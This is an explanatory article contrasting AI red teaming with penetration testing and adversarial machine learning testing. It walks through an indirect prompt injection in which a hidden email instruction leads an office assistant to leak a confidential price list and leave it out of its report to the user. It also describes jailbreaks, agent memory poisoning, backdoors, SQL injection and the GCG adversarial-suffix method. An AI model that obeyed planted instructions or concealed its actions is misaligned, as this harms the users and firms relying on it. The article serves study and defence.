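# How AI red teaming differs from penetration testing and adversarial machine learning testing

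## Language models, agents and the basic terms of security testing

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. Two older practices work on the same principle: penetration testing, which comes from computer security, and adversarial machine learning testing, which comes from research on programs such as image classifiers and spam filters. The vocabulary of these fields overlaps, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point to notable differences in terminology between the communities involved in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). How much the three practices differ depends largely on the system under attack. A language model that can operate other software behaves differently from a web server or an image classifier, starting with how it produces text.

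### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token has a probability of 0.44 of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the". A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Answers, summaries and computer code are all generated this way.

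Chance enters at the moment of picking. The network first gives each token i a raw score, u_i, and a formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The symbol τ is the temperature. Dividing the scores by a small τ exaggerates the gaps between them, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability, while a large τ flattens the gaps. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

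| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Developers mostly use it because always taking the most probable token tends to give generic and repetitive text. Even at a low temperature, replies can vary because they contain many tokens. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.95 at each of twenty steps, it would be chosen every time in only about 36 per cent of runs (0.95 to the twentieth power). As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into always taking the most probable token. In theory, the same input text then always gets the same reply, though deployed models can vary even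 at that setting.

A tester cannot always choose the temperature. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature and two related sampling settings. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an "effort" setting for a later model in the same series. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, but does not fix which tokens it outputs.

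The network's context is the text it takes in. In most products, the context begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for the model's task and tone. The software adds this prompt before the user's text without showing it to the user. A system prompt can be two sentences long or, as with Anthropic's Claude models, thousands of tokens. Special tokens mark where the developer's text ends and the user's begins, but the network processes it all as one sequence.

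Models act on instructions because they are trained to. Developers first train the network to predict text. They then train it on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples of instructions with suitable responses. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a model trained this way seems to learn to follow instructions in general, not just for the tasks in the examples. In a further stage, developers train the model to favour some answers over others, including refusals of harmful requests. Following and refusing are therefore both tendencies in the model's probabilities, not rules that a programmer wrote into the code.

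### Agents and the office assistant

An agent is a language model that can call tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is another program, such as a search engine, a calendar or a database. A tool call is a piece of the model's output, in an agreed format, that names a tool and supplies its input. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and then the model generates its next output. The model is still predicting tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin point out; the only technical change is that some of the tokens now stand for actions.

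The developer decides which tools the model has, but has less control over when the model uses them. With Claude Opus 5.5, for example, a developer can allow tool calls or turn them off, but Anthropic states that requests that try to force one return an error. The recommended alternative is to say in the prompt when a tool applies.

The running example is an invented but ordinary AI office assistant that reads a user's email, searches company files and sends messages. It has the user's permissions, so it can open any file the user can. Its system prompt contains instructions to help with office work and keep company documents confidential. An employee in the purchasing department asks it to deal with the new mail, which includes a message from a supplier asking when the company wants an order delivered.

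1. The software assembles the context from the system prompt, descriptions of the three tools and the employee's request.
2. The model generates a call to the mail tool. The software runs it and adds the new messages to the context, the supplier's among them.
3. The model generates a file search for the order number in the supplier's message. The software adds the matching purchase order.
4. The model generates a call to the messaging tool with a short reply that gives the delivery date. The software sends it.
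5. The model generates a brief report for the employee, then the token that ends the response.

By the fourth step, the context contains text written by the employer, the employee, a colleague who filled in the purchase order, and a stranger at another firm. All of this text can affect what the model generates next.

### Vulnerabilities, attack surfaces and threat models

Vulnerability is the first of a few standard terms that security testers use to describe weaknesses in such a system. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions from different documents. The most common one covers a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A narrower one covers an error, flaw or mistake in computer software. The choice of definition matters for the office assistant because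 it can have a serious weakness even if its code contains no mistakes.

Brooklyn College's lecture notes *Information Security* define an exploit as "a tool (e.g., software) that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system". SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates back to the 1990s, illustrates the difference between the two. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, that practice is the vulnerability. The exploit is a string of characters that the database will run as a command, which may let the visitor copy or alter the entire database.

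A system's attack surface is all the points through which an attacker can influence it. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it similarly, as the ways in which an adversary can get in and potentially do damage. The office assistant's attack surface includes the window where the employee types, every file that the search tool can return, and the mailbox, which anyone with the employee's address can write to.

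Few attackers can use the whole attack surface, so testers write a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. Vassilev and colleagues list possible goals and types of access. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong or attacker-chosen results, extract private information, or use the system in a way its owner forbids. Some attackers can only submit queries, while others can alter documents or web pages that the model will later take in. A few can tamper with the training data or the model itself. Test results depend heavily on which attacker the threat model describes. For example, an assistant that withstands emails from strangers may still fail when a dishonest employee attacks it through the chat window.

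Three terms describe the last entry, the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the same interfaces as ordinary users. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box testing as a way to learn what the worst possible adversary could do. A company testing its own office assistant, built on a model rented from a commercial provider, is typically in a grey-box position because it can examine the system prompt and the tools' code but not the model's internals.

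### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak, one of two kinds of attack specific to models that follow instructions, is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no such rules. Others put the request into a code or a less common language, on the theory that the model can still understand such inputs but its refusal training covered them poorly.

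Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the name to 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the prompt, for example to override the system prompt of a customer service bot. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in content that the model processes while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection and showed how an attacker could plant instructions where an application would later retrieve them. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the application.

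Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which also works by passing off data as a command. David C warns against relying on the comparison. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart when programmers use it properly, whereas a language model has no built-in distinction between the two and only predicts the next token.

The user of the system is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, in which content influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it. The attacker may have planted the text days before the agent acts on it. Jailbreaks and indirect injections can overlap, since text planted in a document can contain a jailbreak.

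### The same task with a planted instruction

Now suppose that the supplier's email comes from an attacker. It contains the same question about the delivery date, but also a request for any AI system that processes the message to send a confidential price list to an outside address. This request can be hidden from the employee. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the risks for companies and public authorities, mentions characters that a model processes but a screen does not display. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) considers an agent that receives an email's metadata, the technical information attached to a message, while the ordinary mail window shows only the body.

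1. The employee makes the same request, and the software assembles the same context as before.
2. The mail tool returns the new messages. The hidden passage enters the context along with the rest.
3. The model generates the search for the purchase order. The passage has also made a second search, for the price list, more probable than it was. In some runs the model generates that call, and in others it does not.
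4. If the call appears, the software runs it, because the format is correct and the employee has permission to open the file. The price list is now in the context.
5. The model may then generate two messages, one with the delivery date and one with the price list.
6. The report to the employee may mention only the first.

*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, tests agents in almost exactly this situation. The user asks an agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and the attacker's message reaches the model as the result of a tool call. Attack success rates vary considerably with the model and the set-up.

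No component in this sequence malfunctioned in the usual sense. The mail tool fetched mail, the search tool stayed within the employee's permissions, and the messaging tool delivered what it received. It is hard to identify a vulnerability under NIST's narrower definition. Under the broader one, the weakness is that a single system takes in text from strangers and can also send company files to them. The threat model is an outsider with only black-box access, an email address and a guess about which documents exist. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating the problem as sorting texts into malicious and harmless, because harmful actions in a working email agent do not come about that way. The example supports this criticism, since the hidden passage does damage only if it leads to a search and a message.

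Three kinds of test could be applied to the office assistant. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a defined set of systems, within a fixed period, to find exploitable flaws and report them for repair. Adversarial machine learning testing measures how a trained model performs when an attacker has altered its inputs or training data within stated limits, and is usually done offline. AI red teaming is adversarial probing of an AI model, or a product built on one, for security failures and harmful behaviour. The first two were developed for systems that did not generate their next step from the text they had just received. The office assistant does, so some of their assumptions may not hold for it.

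## Penetration testing and what its results assume

Much of the office assistant is ordinary software. A web server delivers the page where employees type their requests, and a database stores their past conversations. Penetration testers have attacked systems of this kind for decades. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published for US federal agencies, describes the work in enough detail to show what testers assume.

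### From scope to retest

The guide divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting phases. The client then fixes the vulnerabilities the testers found, and a retest checks the fixes.

During planning, the client and the testers agree on a scope, a list of the systems that the testers may attack, usually identified by network address. They also list systems that are off limits, such as a payroll database that the client cannot risk disrupting. If another firm owns some of the computers, that firm must usually consent in writing. The office assistant's language model runs on the provider's computers, so the company cannot authorise an attack on them by itself.

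The rules of engagement are the written terms of the test. They give the testers permission to do things that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a server. They also set the testing hours and permitted methods, and name the people to contact if the testers cause damage or find a real intruder.

In the discovery phase, testers first find out which computers respond and which programs and versions run on them. They then compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Working by hand is slower than running an automated scanner, but it can reveal new or obscure flaws that the scanner misses.

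In the attack phase, testers try to exploit the vulnerabilities they suspect. After a successful exploit, they often return to discovery. For example, a tester who gains control of a web server can explore the internal network from there and find systems that were invisible from outside. Most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, because several together can give more access than any one alone. The attacks are real and can damage systems, so testers may stop just before a harmful step.

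The testers log their actions throughout, which lets the client tell their attacks from anyone else's. Their final report describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a repair. Once the client has made the repair, the testers can confirm it only by performing what Scarfone and colleagues call "a mirror copy of the original test".

### One flaw in the assistant's web server

Suppose the company hires testers to examine the assistant's web server for two weeks. The server has a help page with a search box that anyone can use without logging in. A tester types a single apostrophe into the box and gets a database error instead of a message saying there are no results. In SQL, the language of database commands, an apostrophe marks the beginning or end of a piece of text. The error suggests that the server inserts search terms directly into a command, which makes SQL injection possible.

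To test this suspicion, the tester enters a search term that closes the quoted text early and adds a request for the table of saved conversations. The help page then displays employees' conversations with the assistant, including some about supplier prices. The tester repeats the request, gets the same result, keeps two lines as evidence and stops.

The report gives the page's address, the exact request and the response. It lists the weakness class as CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. It also gives a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. There is a newer version of CVSS, but the arithmetic of version 3.1 is easier to follow. The tester describes the flaw by choosing from fixed options, each of which has a number:

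| Property of the flaw | Option chosen | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Account needed | None | 0.85 |
| Action needed from a user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

The last two are zero because the help page can read the database but not alter it or shut it down. For a flaw whose effects stay within the system attacked, the score is the sum of two parts:

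Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595

The total is 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 and classes as high. If only logged-in employees could use the search box, the number for the account would drop to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, which is medium.

The developer traces the flaw to one line of code that joins the search term to the command. The developer replaces it with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the search term to the database separately, so the database treats the term as text whatever it contains. The developer also looks for the same pattern elsewhere in the code. Scarfone and colleagues recommend searching for root causes in this way because a single vulnerability often points to a wider failing, such as a development process that leaves security out. In the retest, the tester sends the saved request again and the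 help page shows no results. Several variations also fail, so the tester marks the finding as fixed.

### Scans, penetration tests and cyber red teams

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) complains that people often use "vulnerability testing" and "penetration testing" interchangeably. Vulnerability testing checks for known weaknesses, almost entirely with automated tools. A penetration test also exploits the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get and what data or business processes would be affected. In the example, a scanner might report "possible SQL injection" in the help page's search box, but it would take a tester to establish that the flaw exposes conversations about supplier prices.

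The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, has separate requirements for vulnerability scanning and penetration testing. Organisations that handle payment card data must scan their systems at least once every three months, and after a significant change they must resolve any externally visible vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. Scanning alone does not count as a penetration test, and the council also considers a penetration test inadequate if the testers only try to exploit what a scan has already found.

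A cyber red team imitates a particular adversary against an organisation's live defences, including its people and procedures. For the company in the example, this might be a criminal group that steals price lists. The team could begin with a fraudulent email to the purchasing department and never touch the help page, and one of its main aims would be to find out whether the security staff notice. STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team*, a copy of older NIST requirements, describes red team exercises as extending the objectives of penetration testing. The two overlap, since penetration testers sometimes deceive employees as well, and Scarfone and colleagues list the defenders' ability to detect attacks among the things a penetration test can measure.

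### What the standards claim for a test

Requirement 11.4 of PCI DSS, one of the best-known rules on test timing, requires internal and external penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. Organisations must correct exploitable vulnerabilities according to the risk, then repeat the test to verify the corrections. Service providers that isolate card data from the rest of their network must test that separation every six months. Version 4.0.1, the source of these rules, was still current in June 2026, when the PCI Security Standards Council began collecting comments for the next version.

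A company that tests only once therefore does not meet the standard. Scarfone and colleagues are a little more permissive, writing that an annual test may be enough given the cost and the danger to live systems, but they recommend regular scans between tests.

The PCI Security Standards Council says that nobody can pass or fail a penetration test. The best outcome is a list of vulnerabilities that the organisation did not know about, found before an attacker could find them. According to the council's guidance, a test that finds nothing is typically a sign of poor testing rather than good security.

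Other guidance sets similar limits. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, which reproduces a NIST security requirement, a test can determine how well a system resists adversaries within given constraints of time, resources and skills. Guidance on Cybertzar's website is more specific, stating that a well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested products follow good configuration practice and have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities "at the time of the test". That confidence does not extend to unpublished vulnerabilities or untested components.

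Even a careful test can make a system look safer than it is. Scarfone and colleagues report that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an assessment and loosen them afterwards. Testers also work within agreed hours, while attackers can take as long as they like. If the testers attack a copy of the system to avoid disruption, differences between the copy and the original can hide vulnerabilities.

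### Five working assumptions

Penetration testers do not claim that a clean report proves a system is secure. No standard lists what must be true of a system for finding, repairing and retesting flaws to work, but the procedure depends on five assumptions. The flaw in the help page satisfies all of them.

1. A finding can be reproduced. The tester's request extracted the conversations each time, so the developer could watch it happen and the retest had something to repeat. If the request had worked only now and then, its failure in the retest would have been weak evidence of a repair. Ordinary software does contain some irregular flaws, such as race conditions, which an attacker can exploit only with the right timing.

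2. A finding has a locatable cause that someone can repair. Here it was one line of code. In other cases it is a missing update, a careless setting or poor staff training. Repairing the cause stops more than the attack in the report: the parameterised query defeats every search term that relies on the same mistake, including those that the tester never tried. Some flaws in ordinary software cannot be patched, but testers treat them as exceptions.

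3. The scope can be listed. A web server has a definite set of addresses, pages, input fields and user accounts. Companies often get the list wrong, and the PCI Security Standards Council mentions the discovery of previously unknown systems as one benefit of internal testing. But a forgotten server is still a definite object, and once someone finds it, it can go on the list.

4. Success is plain to see. The tester either has other people's conversations on the screen or does not, and two competent testers would agree about which. Other cases need more knowledge of the business. To decide whether an employee should have been able to approve a particular order, for example, a tester has to know the company's rules. Once the rule is known, there is usually a clear answer.

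5. The result holds until the system changes. As long as nobody alters the code, the database or the settings, the repaired search box will handle the same request in the same way next month. This is why it makes sense to require a new test after a significant change. The assumption covers only the attacks that the testers tried. New methods of attack appear while a system stands still, which is a good reason to have a yearly deadline as well.

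These assumptions are approximations, and experienced testers know the exceptions. For web servers and databases, the assumptions hold well enough that a company can plan its repairs around a penetration test report.

### Continuous testing and AI testers in 2026

A yearly penetration test leaves long gaps for companies that change their software every week, so some firms now sell continuous testing. *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one such service, in which an AI system orders and prioritises the tasks while human testers review the plans and enforce the scope. Cobalt says the service can return findings within 24 hours, with steps to reproduce each one. The company still considers human-led tests better suited to compliance and deeper reviews.

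Continuous testing mainly addresses the fifth assumption, because it shortens the time between a change and the next test. It relies on the first assumption as much as a yearly test does, since steps to reproduce a problem are useful only if the problem recurs.

AI agents have also quickly become capable testers. In *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing*, Curtis and Eisty (2025) reviewed 58 studies and judged that AI-assisted penetration testing was still in its early stages, but the research they covered was already becoming outdated. AppSec Santa, an application security website, reports that the AI agent XBOW ranked first in June 2025 on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report flaws to companies. That December, an agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human testers on a live network of 8,000 computers and cost $18 an hour. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos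 Preview model found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

Criminals use such agents as well. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a November 2026 article by the security testing firm TrustedSec, cites reports by Google and Microsoft of real intrusions that used ARTEX, a platform that coordinates AI agents for attacks. Most of the tools these agents run are familiar scanners, but after a scan the model reads the output, adjusts its requests and pursues leads that a person might have dropped for lack of time. Old or obscure applications used to have some protection because few attackers would spend hours on them. That protection shrinks as agents take over the work, which strengthens the case for testing more often.

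More attempts do not necessarily make a better test; as TrustedSec puts it, "runtime is not coverage". An agent can run for days and still miss what a logged-in manager could do, or waste time on a false alarm. People still have to decide what is in scope and how much evidence is enough.

Many AI agents used in penetration tests struggle to move from one stage of an attack to the next. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. Agents could often manage individual stages, but lost track of which password belonged to which account or kept using a route through the network that no longer existed. On one benchmark, PentestEval, only 31 per cent of attempts succeeded from beginning to end.

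That figure should not be taken as a fixed limit, because the studies go back to early 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The software around the model also affects the results. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best of the systems it was compared with did so in three.

Another failing concerns the fourth assumption. The reviewers found that agents accept plausible-looking output as proof that an attack worked. They recommend checking an action's effects independently instead of letting the model that carried it out decide whether it succeeded. With ordinary software, such a check is usually possible. If an agent reports that it has read the conversations database, a person or a simple program can repeat the request and look at the result.

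In AI penetration testing, the AI is the tester and the target is usually ordinary software, so this work is not a test of AI. An agent could find the flaw in the help page on one run and miss it on the next, because the agent's behavior varies. Once it found a request that exploits the flaw, that request would work every time, because the web server handles it the same way. The same agent might never send the office assistant an email with a hidden instruction, since its task was to break into a server. A person can red-team the assistant by hand with only a mail account.

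Penetration testing and AI red teaming overlap when the penetration testing agent is itself a target. Markovic mentions a study from the review in which an attacker used web content to plant instructions in a web agent's long-term memory, and the instructions carried over to later sessions and other sites. A penetration testing agent also reads pages that strangers control, often while it holds passwords and permission to attack, so its developers have good reason to red-team it before a client lets it onto a network.

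## Adversarial machine learning testing and what it measures

The flaw in the help page was in one line of code. An attacker can make a machine learning model fail even when the code around it is correct, because training, not a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what the model does. Researchers studied such failures long before today's language models. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on learned classifiers back to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004.

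### Four kinds of attack

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy treats predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs, separately from generative AI. Jailbreaks and prompt injection belong to the generative part. Adversarial machine learning testing grew up around predictive models, which face four main kinds of attack:

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | Alters an input so that the model gives it the wrong label |
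| Poisoning | During training | Tampers with the training data or with the model itself |
| Data privacy attack | After training | Uses the model to learn about the data behind it |
| Model extraction | After training | Queries the model to learn its design or build a copy |

Poisoning is hard because the attacker needs some control over training, but models that keep learning from new data are exposed to it. Attackers have sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later messages would get through. A backdoor attack is a more selective form of poisoning in which the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a false label. The finished model then gives that label to any image with the patch.

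A common privacy attack is membership inference, which determines whether a record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a record's presence alone reveals the patient's diagnosis. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so in the simplest version the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's error on it is below a threshold. NIST also classifies model extraction as a privacy attack because it exposes confidential details of the model. An attacker who extracts a close copy of the model can develop evasion attacks on it in private and then try them on the original.

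Evasion is the subject of the field's standard test.

### The evasion problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. To find one, the attacker solves a maximisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the original input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values.
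- y is its correct label.
- δ is the perturbation, a list of changes, one for each value in x.
- f is the model, so f(x + δ) is its output for the altered input.
- L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Training lowers the loss, and the attacker tries to raise it.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and ε is the largest size allowed.

Researchers most often measure the size of a change to an input by the largest change to any single value, called the L∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. The limit also keeps the test fair, because without one an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and claim that the model had made a mistake. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses limits at which the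 correct label should stay the same.

Most methods of solving the problem use the gradient of the loss. This is a list that gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Computing it directly requires white-box access. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

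x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

1. Run the model on x and calculate the loss for the correct label y.
2. Calculate the gradient with respect to the input values.
3. Discard the sizes in the gradient and keep only the signs.
4. Add ε to each value with a plus sign and subtract ε from each value with a minus sign.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. It can also fail to find any perturbation that works, because the gradient of a neural network changes as the input changes.

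Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recalculating the gradient each time:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(gradient of L at x_t))

1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the limit.
2. Take an FGSM step, but with α in place of ε.
3. Apply the projection Π, which moves any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit.
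4. Repeat until the loss stops rising.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though the experiment could not rule out rare, more damaging perturbations.

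### A perturbation worked out by hand

Suppose a small program checks scanned delivery notes for a signature. It looks at four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and calculates a score:

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.5

A positive score means "signed" and a negative score means "unsigned". The attacker has a signed note that the program labels correctly, and may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1. For this note, lowering the score raises the loss, so FGSM lowers pixels with positive weights and raises pixels with negative weights.

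| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Altered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The program now labels the note "unsigned". All four changes lower the score, by a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, the largest drop possible within the limit. PGD with steps of 0.04 reaches the same point in three steps, the last shortened by the projection. Random changes do much worse, since only two of the sixteen ways to raise or lower every pixel by 0.1 bring the score below zero.

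This difference grows with the size of the image. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.1, and each pixel can change by at most 0.01, a coordinated perturbation can shift the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to argue that even simple models can be vulnerable. They tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate to 99 per cent.

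### Robust accuracy and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test items that a model labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack can lower the signature checker's score, or raise it for an unsigned note, by up to 8ε. A note therefore survives only if its score is on the correct side of zero by more than that. Suppose ten test notes have margins of 2.1, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, the last being a note that the program gets wrong without any attack. If no pixel is too close to black or white for the full change, the results are:

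| Limit ε | Margin needed | Notes that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.04 | above 0.32 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.1 | above 0.8 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | above 1.6 | 2 | 20% |

The same model scores anywhere from 90 to 20 per cent depending on ε, the limit on how much the attack may change each input, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the tester states that limit.

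These figures are exact because the program is linear. Calculating exact robust accuracy for a neural network is generally infeasible, so testers calculate bounds instead. An attack gives an upper bound, since the model may also fail on perturbations the attack missed. A certified method gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the limit changes the label. One such method, randomised smoothing, takes the most likely label when random noise is added to the input. Certified bounds are often much lower than the results of attacks, and certified methods can reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computing time.

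RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues set up, uses upper bounds. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and applies the same limits to every model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46 per cent against the strongest attack in their own tests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking now has an accuracy of 93.6 per cent on unaltered images and 75.28 per cent under attack at a limit of 8/255. The attacks therefore make the model mislabel about 18 more images in every 100.

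Upper bounds on robustness can be far too high if the attacks are weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven of them. Some defences had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks, and the adversarial examples still existed. Researchers now expect adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or adjusts for the particular defence.

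The signature checker has no faulty line of code to replace, so a penetration tester's second assumption, that a finding has a locatable cause, already fails here. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. In an early trial by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. It also tends to make models less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the limit.

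### Applying the test to the office assistant

An adversarial machine learning test fixes a dataset, a perturbation limit, a correct label for each item and usually a single model, which the testers run offline. These conditions let laboratories compare results without coordinating, and sometimes prove a bound. Each condition is difficult to meet when testing the office assistant.

The perturbation limit is the hardest to carry over. An attacker who emails the assistant can write the whole message rather than disguise a small change to someone else's. Counting altered words would not help much, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction while adding three paragraphs of small talk may change nothing. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The prompt with the picture means the same as one with the word in plain English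 but differs from it by many characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain version may answer the drawn one.

Most of the assistant's tasks also have no single correct label. The supplier's question about the delivery date has many good answers, and even sending out a price list is right when a customer has asked for one and the company allows it. Testers can instead choose one forbidden outcome, such as the confidential list reaching an outside address, and check whether it happens. This gives a clear yes or no for that attack goal but misses every other kind of harm, such as a reply that quotes a wrong price.

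Testers can store a few hundred emails and reuse them as a fixed dataset, but the assistant's input also includes its search results, which depend on what the model has just generated. Testing the model alone is also inadequate, because a planted instruction does damage only through the model's tools.

RobustBench also requires models to process inputs fully deterministically, a condition that most descriptions of these tests omit. Croce and colleagues explain that a randomised classifier may label the same input differently from one run to the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition. The office assistant would not qualify because it samples its tokens at random.

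### Gradient attacks on language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the evasion formula to jailbreaks. Its attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves a forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix of tokens that often looks like nonsense.

A request has no single correct answer, so GCG targets the opening words of a reply that agrees to help. A model that starts by agreeing tends to continue with the forbidden content. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of those opening words, so here the attacker wants it low. Instead of limiting the size of changes with ε, GCG limits them to the token positions in the suffix, where any token may appear.

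An attacker cannot make a token slightly larger in the way that one can brighten a pixel, so the search works by replacement:

1. Start with a suffix of filler tokens.
2. For each position, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target words more probable, and put the best on a shortlist.
3. Draw a random batch of single replacements from the shortlists and run the model on each to measure its actual loss.
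4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss and repeat.

The search uses the gradient only to narrow the choice of tokens, because trying every one in every position would take too long. Zou and colleagues ran the search on several requests and several models at once, which produced suffixes that also worked on requests and models outside the search.

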